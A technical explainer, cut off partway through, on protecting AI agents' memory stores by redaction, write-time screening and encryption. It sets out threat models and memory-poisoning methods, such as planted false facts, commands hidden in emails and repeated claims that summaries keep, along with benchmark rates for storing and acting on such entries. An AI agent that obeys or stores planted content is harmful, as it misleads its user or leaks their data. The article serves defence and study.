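# Sanitising and encrypting AI agents' memory stores: what is protected and what stays exposed

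## How agent memory works and who can attack it

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it use tools, such as a mail client or a web browser, until it finishes a task. The model works from its context, which is all the text the program gives it when it produces a response, and retains none of that text after the session ends. To let the agent remember information such as a user's habits, the program saves notes in files or a database, called the memory store, and puts some of them back into the context later.

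Those notes often contain private information and influence what the agent does, so developers have reason to protect them. Two common safeguards are sanitising and encryption at rest. Sanitising means cleaning or rejecting text before the agent stores it. Redaction removes or replaces secrets and personal data, while write-time screening decides whether a candidate memory may enter the store. Encryption at rest makes the stored data unreadable without a key, and authorised programs decrypt it whenever they read it. How much either safeguard protects depends on how a note enters the store, where its copies are kept, and who can access it along the way.

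### The path of a memory

Take an office assistant that handles one employee's mail and calendar. Three notes in its store will serve as the running example:

- Note (a) records a clinic appointment and the password to the clinic's patient portal.
- Note (b) records a project deadline.
- Note (c) records that a colleague's email address has changed. The assistant took this from an incoming email, and it is false.

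Note (c) began as a message from a stranger. The assistant loaded the message into its context while going through the inbox, and the model selected the new address to save. It wrote a short statement of fact, without recording who sent the address or that nobody had checked it. The program saved the entry with a time stamp and indexed it, typically by computing an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and lets software find similar texts. A week later, the employee asks the assistant to send the colleague a draft contract. The program searches the store, finds note (c) and copies it into the context, where the model reads it as ordinary text next to the employee's request.

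In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) define a memory system as a triple M = (S, W, R). S is the persistent store. The write function W: C → S takes the context C and produces an update to the store. The retrieval function R: Q → P(E) takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries E, where P(E) is the set of all such subsets. Because W works on the whole context, any text that gets into the context, including a stranger's email, can affect what the agent stores. Neither function has an argument for where a piece of text came from. Dash and colleagues point out that agents retrieve entries without verifying their origin and then treat them as trusted knowledge.

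*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes retrieval as picking a bounded subset of the memory store, by comparing embeddings or matching keywords, and inserting it into the next prompt. A note that the search doesn't select has no effect on that response. Agents also differ in when they retrieve entries. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, loads a snapshot of its persistent memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions that open the context) at the start of each session. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own machines, searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. On Hermes, note (c) would therefore be in the context from the start of every session, whatever the employee asked for. Dash and colleagues found that planted entries took effect far more often on Hermes.

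*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents compress and merge stored entries and let old ones decay. A claim can become more certain in the process. In an experiment the survey describes, a user made a claim in one session, and the agent's stored note sometimes expressed it more confidently than the user had. When the experimenters edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less in a fresh session. One item may also leave traces in the raw dialogue log, a summary, the search index and an audit record, so the password in note (a) could easily be in several places, only one of which the employee can see.

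### What agents store, and what sets off a write

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, and includes all three of the assistant's notes. Experience memory records what the agent did and how it turned out, so that the agent can repeat successes and avoid failures. Procedural memory holds step-by-step instructions that the agent loads and follows when a similar task comes up. Dash and colleagues regard procedural memory as the higher-impact target because a bad procedure directly governs execution, while a false fact has to pass through the model's reasoning before it does any damage.

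Entries get into the store by four routes, which differ in what triggers the write and in what decides the content.

The simplest route is an explicit instruction. The employee tells the assistant to remember the clinic appointment and the portal password, and the assistant stores them as note (a). The instruction triggers the write and is also the assistant's reason for accepting the content, but nothing guarantees that it came from the employee. A language model receives its whole context as a single sequence of text, with nothing in its structure that separates the user's commands from the contents of a web page, so a command in a web page can trigger a write in the same way.

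Under a standing policy, the system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important. Any incoming text can then trigger a write if the model judges that it qualifies. The agent saved note (c) this way because a change of address looks like something an office assistant should keep.

Summarisation is the third route. When the context fills up or the session ends, many agents condense the history and save the result. Note (b) might be what remains of a long exchange about a project. The system's threshold triggers the write, and the model selects which details are important enough to keep. Summarising prompts typically don't require the model to separate the user's own statements from text the agent read elsewhere.

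Finally, an agent may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Suppose the assistant runs into an error while filing an expense report, works around it, and saves the successful steps as a skill. A new workflow, a recovery from an error, or a correction by the user can trigger this, and the agent alone decides whether the steps are worth reusing. Hermes creates skills this way, but the version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues tested does not.

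Of the routes into memory, only explicit instruction requires a request, and in commercial products most writes seem to be unrequested. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) cite earlier research on ChatGPT in which users had not initiated 96% of the memory entries, and 28% contained personal information. They also audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented users with distinctive personal details, had them hold ordinary conversations with each assistant, and then questioned the assistants to find out what they had stored. The assistants kept many details, including demographics, family relationships and health information. On average, the memory that users could inspect contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored.

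Jarin and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user pasted in a document or email that happened to contain a phrase such as "remember". Storage of sensitive attributes rose by 25% on Copilot, 15% on Claude and 10% on Gemini, compared with conversations without such a phrase. None of the companies publishes how its memory works, so the researchers could only measure it from the outside, by asking the assistants. Even so, given these results, we can't safely assume that note (a) would exist only because the employee wanted it to.

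### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people and programs entitled to it. Integrity usually means that information stays complete and correct, and that only authorised parties change it. Note (a) is mainly a confidentiality problem. Note (b) is perhaps mildly confidential, but its integrity matters more, because the employee would suffer more if somebody moved the deadline by a week than if somebody read the note.

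Note (c) does not fit the usual sense of integrity well. Nobody broke into the store, and the record is exactly what the assistant wrote, but it was already wrong when it was written. Lin and colleagues therefore use a wider definition for agent memory, under which integrity concerns whether writing and transforming an entry preserves the information and the authority that a later decision may rely on. An unauthorised edit violates integrity in this sense, and so does an authorised summariser that turns a tentative remark into a fact. Tampering and false entries need separate treatment, because a measure that detects tampering with stored records may do nothing for a record that was false from the start.

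### Six attackers

Security researchers describe attackers by what they can reach. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) uses four classes of increasing strength: an outsider who can only craft malicious inputs, a tenant on the same cloud hardware, the operator of that hardware, and an agent that is itself compromised. For a memory store, it helps to group attackers by where they sit along the memory's path.

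| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Storage thief, who obtains a disk, a backup or an exposed cloud folder | A copy of the records, indexes and logs in it; no contact with the running agent | Confidentiality |
| Database operator, or an intruder using the operator's account | Live records, indexes and snapshots, with the power to edit, delete or restore them | Both |
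| Malware on the host | Memory files, access tokens, any keys kept on the machine, and text the agent has decrypted | Both |
| Another user of the same agent | Entries that a shared search returns; often also the ability to add entries | Both |
| Author of an email or web page | Only the text that the agent reads | Integrity directly; confidentiality if the text induces the agent to send data out |
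| Malicious tool provider | Data the agent passes to the tool, and the tool's output, which enters the context and may become a memory | Both |

Stealing stored memory takes no great skill. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* warns that a misconfigured access policy is enough to expose an unencrypted store, including the reasoning and intermediate tool results that agents keep there. The thief gets notes (a) and (b) but cannot change what the assistant later reads unless the misconfiguration also allows writing, which would make the thief more like an operator.

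In Forough and colleagues' classification, a malicious infrastructure operator can read and modify a running machine's unprotected memory and its storage snapshots. An operator could, for example, restore last month's snapshot to bring back a superseded version of note (b). This tampering could be hard to notice because the assistant really did write everything in the old version.

In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that an infostealer, a type of malware that collects credentials, had copied a victim's OpenClaw directory. The stolen files included the agent's memory files, a token for connecting to the agent and the private key of the victim's device. The malware collected sensitive file types and directories with certain names, which captured the agent's files even though it had no component aimed at AI agents. Hudson Rock, the cybercrime intelligence firm that found the infection,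 expects versions built to target agents to follow. The case shows only theft, but malware that can read a user's files can often write to them too.

When several people share an agent, its memory can leak one user's information to another even if nobody is malicious. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent learns one member's preferred crystallography methods and writes them into a shared playbook. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the answer may reveal the first member's unpublished research direction. Lin and colleagues trace such leaks to pooled retrieval, which searches everyone's entries together. They also describe an attack in which someone who can only ask the agent questions gets it to store malicious records that later surface for another user.

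Someone who writes an email or web page has the least access of the six attackers. In the threat model of Dash and colleagues, this attacker cannot read or modify the store, cannot pose as the user, and does not know which model the agent runs on. The attacker can only put text where the agent will read it. If the model treats that text as an instruction, the attack is a prompt injection. If the agent stores false or hostile content that affects its later behaviour, the attack is memory poisoning. This content need not contain an instruction, as note (c) illustrates. Poisoning needs only one successful write, whereas a prompt injection must be in the context each time it is to work.

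Companies already attempt this for commercial reasons. Microsoft (2026) found websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons carry hidden instructions for the visitor's assistant to favour the company in future recommendations. It counted more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These are counts of attempts, and give little indication of how many assistants changed their memory as a result. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated such a change on a travel-booking chatbot it had built on Amazon's agent service, which could read external websites. Each user of the chatbot had an isolated memory, which confines the damage to one person but does not keep the planted entry out of that person's memory.

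Outsiders can also reach confidential data through the agent. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single email made Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. A malicious tool provider is in an even stronger position, because the agent sends it data during normal use and reads its replies. If the assistant uses a third-party scheduling service to arrange the clinic visit, the service learns about the visit, and the assistant may save the service's reply as its next note.

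Studies of memory security tend to cover one part of this table at a time. Dash and colleagues exclude privileged attackers and shared stores from their study. Forough and colleagues concentrate on the infrastructure operator and state that hardware protection does not address the effects of prompt injection. A defence that performs well in one study may never have been tested against the attackers in the other.

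### The official advice

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, recommends both sanitising and encryption. Its *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) matches security controls to the phases of an AI system's life. In *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, RAND advises developers to disable, encrypt or purge stored memory that the system no longer needs, so that it cannot be retrieved. For sanitising, RAND recommends in the guide's tables of controls pattern matching to find and redact sensitive information before processing, and strict validation to filter out harmful or sensitive inputs.

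In the memory control, encrypting a note that the agent has finished with takes it out of use, much as deletion would, provided the agent can no longer decrypt it. Encryption at rest for a note in daily use is different, because the software has to decrypt the note at every retrieval. RAND lists prompt injection among the threats related to this control. Deletion clearly helps against it, because the agent cannot act on a planted note that no longer exists. It is much harder to see how encryption at rest would help while the store is in use.

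*Secure agent memory and state*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, covers live stores in more detail and ranks organisations on five levels of maturity. At the lowest level, agents and users share one unencrypted memory and nothing checks what goes into it. Level two adds encryption at rest and checks on the type, length and format of entries. Level three adds filters for personal data and for the content of entries. Only level four adds a cryptographic check, on every read, that the record is unaltered. An organisation at level two could therefore hold note (c) in a correctly formatted, encrypted record.

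AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* says that every write into memory is a trust decision, and that developers must check tool outputs, messages from other agents and the agent's own summaries as strictly as they check what users type. Microsoft's guidance gives a reason for this strictness, describing memory as both high-value data and a "control plane", a part of the system that determines how the rest behaves.

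None of this guidance is organised by attacker. RAND pairs its controls with public lists of threats, and AWS pairs its recommendations with common mistakes, so a developer who follows both still has to work out which attackers they stop. That means working out which rows of the table redaction covers, which screening covers, and which encryption still covers once the assistant has decrypted a note and the model is reading it.

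## Removing secrets and personal data before storage

To redact a note, software has to find the sensitive passages and decide what to replace them with. Suppose the assistant is about to save note (a) as, "Anna Keller, fertility clinic on Hill Street, 12 March, 9:30. Portal password: tulip-482."

### Finding what to remove

The detectors that need the least computation are patterns, which describe the fixed shape of an identifier. Many access keys start with a known prefix followed by a set number of characters, and an email address has a domain after its @ sign. Long numbers are harder because an order number can look just like a card number, but a checksum helps. For a payment card, the software doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds the results to the remaining digits. In a valid card number the total is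 a multiple of ten, so the test rules out nine in ten random numbers of the right length. Patterns are much less useful for finding passwords people make up, and might catch "tulip-482" only because the word "password" comes before it.

Names have no fixed format, so named-entity recognition uses a trained model to label words as people, places or organisations based on the words around them. It would probably label "Anna Keller" and "Hill Street", but it could easily miss "fertility clinic", which describes a kind of place rather than naming one. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the text the model was trained on. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) cites a model trained on one collection of clinical notes that found only 39% of the names in another, where dictionary-based tools found 97%.

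A language model can consider the meaning of the whole note. In the redactor from *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026), the model keeps each private detail, removes it or replaces it with something generic, depending on how much a good answer needs it. Such a redactor could keep the time of the appointment and remove the password. But if the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the unredacted text.

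Burkin combined all three kinds of detector in DeidSharp, an open-source tool for medical notes that runs entirely on a local machine. The detectors work in parallel, and the program replaces everything that any of them flags. The language model reads the text in overlapping chunks of 2,000 characters and lists passages to remove. The program then looks for each passage in the note and ignores any that the model invented or reworded. If one detector fails, the whole run stops, so that a note it didn't finish checking isn't mistaken for one with nothing to remove.

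On the notes used for development, pattern matching alone found 26% of the identifiers, named-entity recognition 87% and the language model 96%. The final test used nursing notes with 889 identifiers, all realistic fakes that researchers had substituted for the real ones. The most thorough combination of methods missed ten, but only a little over half of the passages it removed were identifiers. Without named-entity recognition, the tool found 96.5% of the identifiers, and 83% of what it removed was identifying. Burkin also had the language model check its own findings, but the model discarded a quarter of the correct ones.

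Agents mostly store material from conversations. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on simulated chats in English and Chinese. The paper's own small model, trained for this task, had a recall of 87%, against 78% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The score also depends on whether the detector assigned the right category and level of sensitivity. Privacy Filter has only eight categories, so it probably missed less text than its 34% suggests.

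### What to put in its place

Once the software has found the sensitive passages, it can treat them in four ways.

| Method | Note (a) as stored | What the assistant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Fertility clinic, 12 March, 9:30." | Use what remains, without knowing that anything is missing |
| Typed placeholders | "[PERSON], fertility clinic on [STREET], 12 March, 9:30. Portal password: [PASSWORD]." | See that a password exists and ask for it |
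| Consistent pseudonyms | "Maria Lind, fertility clinic on Oak Road, 12 March, 9:30." | Connect this note with others about "Maria Lind" |
| Tokens with a vault | "[PERSON_1], fertility clinic on [STREET_1], 12 March, 9:30. Portal password: [PASSWORD_1]." | Have a program put the originals back when it needs them |

Pseudonyms work better for names than for passwords, because a made-up password is of no use to anyone. As Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAT-Bench*, EU data protection law still applies to pseudonymous data, and exempts data only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person from it, directly or indirectly.

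A vault is a separate, protected database that links each token to its original. Chen and colleagues built a system that keeps the vault on the user's device. A detector on the device replaces private details with numbered, typed tokens before anything goes to the cloud. The cloud agent stores and reasons about the tokens, and the device puts the originals back into the reply. The cloud operator never receives the password, but malware on the device could take the whole vault. For passwords, a developer can also have the login tool fetch the original from the vault, so the model handles only the token.

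Chen and colleagues measured how each method affects accuracy by asking 615 questions about simulated users whose histories were stored in one of three memory systems. One of the systems, Mem0, answered 69% correctly with unredacted memory, 27% when asterisks replaced every private detail, 64% with numbered placeholders, and 68% when the placeholders also gave the type of detail. The methods ranked in the same order on the other two systems. The results also depend heavily on which model detects the private details. When GPT-5.2 did this instead of the purpose-trained model, Mem0's accuracy with typed placeholders dropped from 68% to 32%.

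Typed tokens with a vault therefore appear to offer a very good trade-off. But Chen and colleagues measured privacy by how accurately the detector found private details, which doesn't show what an attacker could infer from the remaining text.

### What redacted notes still reveal

Even if the detectors correctly remove the name, the street and the password from note (a), the note still records that somebody has an appointment at a fertility clinic on 12 March. The note sits in the employee's own store, next to other notes about the same person, so a thief who knows whose store it is can guess who has the appointment. Jarin and colleagues audited commercial assistants and concluded that filtering out identifiers is insufficient, because the assistants also stored many sensitive facts that identify nobody by themselves.

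Text can still reveal a lot about people after identifiers are removed. In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran several redactors on 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer personal details, such as age, occupation and nationality, about everyone in each judgment. A named-entity redactor masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, but the model could still recover about two thirds of the personal details. The most protective method, which used Gemma 3 to paraphrase each judgment, protected only 68% of the details.

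Redaction can also protect one person better than others. In the same study, one method repeatedly rewrote each judgment until a model could no longer infer details about the applicant. With GPT-4.1, it protected 45% of the applicant's details but only 36% across all the people in the text. An assistant's memory also holds details about colleagues, relatives and clients, and a redactor designed to protect the user may well leave those details exposed.

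Krčo and colleagues measured how often an attacker could re-identify people from transcripts. They generated transcripts about fictional people with realistic US census characteristics, ran them through redaction tools, and had GPT-4.1 guess the missing details. A person counted as re-identified if the attacker recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or narrowed the candidates to fewer than five people. After redaction with Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft, the attacker succeeded in 41% of cases, and in 77% when the identifiers appeared in unusual forms, such as odd formatting or slang. When GPT-4.1 did the redaction, using a prompt that Anthropic publishes, the rates were 26% and 58%. When the text only implied the details, the attacker re-identified 32% of people from unredacted transcripts, and most tools hardly lowered that figure.

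In that benchmark, a redactor that rewrites the text in rounds, checking each version against a simulated attacker, brought re-identification down to 2% when it had the exact list of details the attacker would look for. With Presidio's generic list, the rate was 56%. Developers of general-purpose assistants can't know in advance which details will matter for which user, so their situation will usually be closer to the one with the generic list.

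Real people can also be identified cheaply. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and personal links, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn page are probably easier to find than most, but a summary of someone's work, interests and circumstances is much like an assistant's memory of its user.

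Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started from 53 interviews with real professionals, chosen because an agent could already identify the speaker. After redaction with Presidio, agents running on three different models still identified 26, 27 and 40 of the speakers. The researchers' own method has a model search the web for whatever makes each speaker recognisable, then rewrites only those passages. It cut the number identified to between zero and seven. All of these rates are higher than they would be for ordinary text because of how the interviews were selected, but the difference between the methods is large.

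*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) reports that 8.5% of a language model's inferences about study participants concerned medical conditions. Participants confirmed some of these, including an inference that the participant or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition.

### How harmless notes add up

Redactors usually check one note at a time, but a sensitive fact may be spread over several. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to note (a). A user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions the code for booking it. Later, the agent finds a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. None of these notes is sensitive alone, but together they show where and when the user attends counselling.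 A redactor could not have caught this when the agent saved the date, because the notes that made the date sensitive did not exist yet.

Yang and colleagues built 288 synthetic cases of this kind and gave a model an ordinary task that did not require the sensitive fact. The model still stated the complete fact in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the memory system. These figures cover only what the model disclosed during the task, and someone with a copy of the store could look for such connections deliberately.

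The connections between notes strongly affected disclosure. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues took names and identifiers that appeared in several notes and replaced them with a different label in each place, leaving the service, clinic and date visible. Disclosure fell from 15% of cases to 2% with a memory system called MemGPT, and from 16% to 8% with another, A-Mem. This is a serious weakness of consistent pseudonyms, because calling the same person "Maria Lind" in every note lets both the assistant and a thief connect the notes.

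Ordinary facts can also identify a person when enough of them accumulate. Krčo and colleagues tested texts that had no direct identifiers but included up to nine facts such as occupation, state and date of birth. Re-identification still reached 60% after Presidio had processed the texts. A memory store that grows for months will easily contain more than nine such facts.

### What the assistant loses

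More thorough redaction lowers these risks, but mostly by removing information the assistant could have used. In Li and colleagues' 53 interviews, Presidio preserved 96% of the useful content, while their own, much safer method preserved 72% to 76%. A technique that swaps words at random to give a mathematical privacy guarantee prevented every identification at its strictest setting, but preserved none of the useful content.

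Anonymising an agent's memories can make it less useful over the long term. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes from US census records, who talked to a support agent over 80 sessions. The agent saved a summary after each session. When these summaries were anonymised before storage, a model could infer fewer attributes from them. The agent's answers stayed nearly as helpful for the request at hand, but it lost most of its ability to carry forward what the user had said earlier, which is the main reason for having a memory. The best trade-off in the study came from leaving the summaries unchanged and telling the agent not to state or presuppose personal attributes in conversation, which led users to reveal fewer of them.

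Yang and colleagues saw a steeper loss in performance when they masked personal values in the notes that a model received. Masking stopped all disclosure of the sensitive facts, but the share of tasks completed, already low, fell from 20% to 5% with A-Mem and from 18% to 7% with MemGPT. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) reports a much smaller test, in which a judging model rated the answer to the unredacted prompt as better in 78% of 50 cases with personal data and 80% of 50 cases with secrets.

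Faulty redaction can also make a note wrong. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of language models that redact clinical records, warns that mistakes may change medically relevant facts. If a redactor replaced 12 March with a made-up date, the employee would miss the appointment.

Removing some kinds of data reduces an assistant's usefulness much more than removing others. When Chen and colleagues replaced only passwords, keys and similar credentials with tokens, accuracy on their benchmark fell by at most a third of a percentage point. A leaked password does immediate harm, and an assistant rarely needs to reason about one, so there is little reason to keep it in a note. The appointment is a harder case. The assistant could save it as "Hill Street, 12 March, 9:30", which is enough for a reminder and leaves out the kind of clinic, but anyone who looks up the address may work it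 out.

### Every copy, from the start

Redacting the note is not enough if the original text is also stored elsewhere. If an agent logs the raw conversation and redacts only the note it makes from it, "tulip-482" stays in the log, and a later summary of that log can bring the password back into memory. Summaries are also hard to control. Kaneko and colleagues instructed their summarising model to record only what the user had said, but its summaries also included the agent's guesses when the user had not corrected them.

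An attacker can sometimes reconstruct a text from its embedding, so the software should redact the text before computing the embedding. If it redacts a note that is already stored, it also has to replace the note's embedding and any summaries and backups that still contain the removed data.

A redactor can leak sensitive data if it logs the text it finds. Burkin avoided this by having DeidSharp's detectors report only the position and category of each passage they flag.

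Built-in filters may cover only some copies of the data. AWS states that its agent memory service, AgentCore Memory, filters personal data from long-term records by default. The service produces those records from events the agent has already written to short-term storage, so a developer who also wants to keep a password out of short-term storage has to remove it before that first write.

Removing a secret before storage protects it from everyone who later reads the store, including someone who steals the encryption key years later. Encryption alone can't do this, because the assistant has to decrypt a note to use it, and the text is then within reach of malware on the host, tool providers and people who send malicious emails. Removal protects only the store, however. The model received the password when the employee typed it, and the company that runs the model may have kept a record of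 the conversation. Moving the password to a vault also loses some of this protection, since the password is then stored again and its safety depends on who can open the vault.

Redaction does not check whether a note is true. In note (c), a detector would flag the colleague's supposed new address as personal data, and a system with a vault would replace it with a token. When the employee asked the assistant to send the draft contract, the system would restore the false address. Deleting all email addresses would prevent this mistake, but it would also remove the genuine ones. AWS warns that its default filter for personal data does not replace checks against prompt injection and policy violations, which developers must add themselves.

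## Screening for planted instructions and false facts before storage

Write-time screening is the part of sanitising meant to stop entries like note (c). The software checks each candidate memory for hostile or unreliable content, then stores it, rejects it or holds it for a person to review.

### The screening pipeline

A pipeline usually runs the cheap checks first and the expensive ones last:

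1. **Decode and normalise.** An attacker can hide words from a keyword filter with base64, an encoding that turns any text into a string of letters and digits, or by swapping letters for lookalikes from another alphabet. Language models can often read both. The software decodes what it can, restores the usual letters and deletes invisible characters, so that the later steps work on readable text.
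2. **Check structure and length.** A schema sets out which fields a memory must have, their types and their maximum lengths. It rules out a "preference" that runs to three pages.
3. **Match patterns.** The software searches for phrases that are typical of injected instructions, such as a command to disregard earlier ones.
4. **Run a classifier or a judging model.** A classifier is a fairly small model trained on labelled examples of hostile and harmless text. A judging model is a general language model with instructions to assess the candidate. In *MemPoison* (2026), for example, the judge receives the candidate, a label for its source and a summary of what is already in memory. The judge reads the attacker's text too, so the attacker can try to persuade it.
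5. **Compute a trust score.** The software combines the results into a number, typically between 0 and 1.
6. **Store, reject or quarantine.** AWS recommends blocking and logging clearly harmful entries, and sending ambiguous ones to a queue for human review along with the agent, session, time and source. It also recommends an alarm for when the rejection rate rises, since that may be the first sign of an attack.

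The screening stages differ widely in how many injections they catch. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested Aegis, an open-source memory system with four screening stages, on 263 direct injections and 250 of the kind that arrive in tool outputs. The first stage, a structure check, caught none. The second, a detector for passwords and personal data, caught 62% of the injections in tool outputs because they happened to contain strings that looked like credentials. The third, a set of patterns written to find injections, caught 14% of the direct injections and no additional ones in tool outputs. With a judging model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the last stage, the full pipeline caught 74% of the direct injections and 83% of those in tool outputs.

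Haiku on its own, with a different set-up, caught 93% of the injections in tool outputs, so the extra layers did not make the pipeline more accurate than a good judge. But the first three stages are fast enough to run on every write. They took tens of microseconds per entry, compared with about 200 milliseconds for the trained classifiers in the same test.

### Every route into the store

Note (c) arrived through the mail client, one of the assistant's tools, which shows why AWS wants developers to check more than what users type. If a colleague's agent had read the inbox and passed on the news, the false address would have reached the assistant in that agent's message, with no trace of the stranger who wrote it.

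Summaries need their own check because summarising changes the text. An attacker can scatter paraphrases of one claim through a document so that no single passage looks unusual. The summariser treats the repetition as a sign of importance and writes the claim once, as a clean statement. A filter on only the document or only the summary can miss the attack, since the fragments look harmless and the summary no longer shows the repetition. AWS therefore recommends screening in its own memory service before the agent writes an event to short-term storage and again before the service merges events into long-term records.

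### What detectors catch

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 benign ones. Each attack case places hostile text in something the agent reads during a task, such as a file or an email. After the session, a judging model checks the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. A new session then begins with a related request to test whether the agent acts on what it stored. The researchers tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The table's figures for later influence cover only the attacks that reached the store.

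| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: influenced a later session | Hermes: stored | Hermes: influenced a later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that takes effect when the user says yes | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary keeps it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact presented as ordinary knowledge | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
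| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Hostile step in a reusable procedure | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an attempt succeeds from start to finish. For a false fact presented as ordinary knowledge, the kind of attack closest to note (c), that chance is about 27% on Hermes and 0.5% on OpenClaw.

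Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. They divided the attacks into those with explicit markers, such as a command or suspicious repetition, and those that resemble ordinary content. They also retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Benign texts flagged | Caught, explicit markers | Caught, resembling ordinary content | After retraining: caught / benign flagged |
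|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 47.67% / 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% | not tested |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 61.00% / 8.67% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 61.60% / 2.67% |

PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters as its judge, did best by a wide margin, but it still missed more than half of the attacks that resemble ordinary content. Retraining helped little overall. It made CommandSans much less prone to false alarms, but PromptArmor became slightly worse at both catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. After retraining, PIGuard caught nearly half of the less obvious attacks but flagged sixteen times as many benign texts as before.

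These results are limited because both agents ran on a single model, and because the researchers gave the agent hostile text from email, chat and web pages in a labelled block instead of letting it fetch the text with a tool. PromptArmor's judge was Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and a current one would probably catch more of the disguised commands. In Karunanidhi's tests, the newer of two judging models caught 93% of the injections in tool outputs and the older one caught 67%.

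### Rare attacks and false alarms

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but almost everything an agent wants to store is harmless. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 candidate entries are hostile, and that PromptArmor performs on them as it did in MPBench:

- It catches 10 × 0.6767, or about 7, of the hostile entries. The other 3 enter the store.
- It blocks 9,990 × 0.01, or about 100, of the benign ones.
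- Of its roughly 107 alerts, 7 are real, which is about 1 in 16.

In general, if *p* is the share of hostile entries, *t* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is this small, this share depends mostly on *f*. For half of the alerts to be real in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07%. If all ten hostile entries resembled ordinary content, the detector would miss 6 of them and they would be stored, and only 1 alert in 25 would be real.

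The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain. Nearly all the detection rates that Dash and colleagues report are multiples of 1/300, which suggests that they tested the detectors on about 300 benign texts. If so, the 1% represents three false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%.

The developer has to decide what happens to the 100 harmless entries. If the software rejects them, the assistant lacks information its user expected it to have, and nobody finds out why. If it quarantines them, someone has to read all 107 entries to find the 7 harmful ones. With a personal assistant, the reviewer is probably the employee, who may well start approving everything after the first dozen harmless entries.

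Ordinary conversation seems to cause fewer false alarms. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested two screens on 750 turns of harmless dialogue, running each screen three times. The first, a set of eight injection patterns, never matched. The second, a small Gemini model that labelled each turn as benign or suspicious, blocked the same three turns (0.4%) in every run. The model screen increased token use by 1.5% and did not detectably reduce the accuracy of the agent's answers, although the test could easily have missed a drop of one or two percentage points.

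The dialogues contained no work email or tool output, and some detectors do much worse on text about computer security. Karunanidhi tested ten detector configurations on 339 harmless sentences containing words that often appear in injections. Two widely used classifiers flagged 43% of the sentences, while the judging models flagged about 4%. An IT employee using one of those classifiers could lose two in five notes about computer security.

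### Trust scores

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests a trust score on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients by writing database code. All staff share the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who plants the claim that one patient's records have moved to another patient's number. A doctor who later asks about the first patient may get the second patient's data.

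The score starts from a guard model's assessment of whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether its answer is correct. The software then adjusts the score, for example if the entry contains a phrase typical of this attack. It stores only entries that score high enough. Sunil and colleagues ran 101 attack queries against the system in two configurations, each using a single model as both agent and guard.

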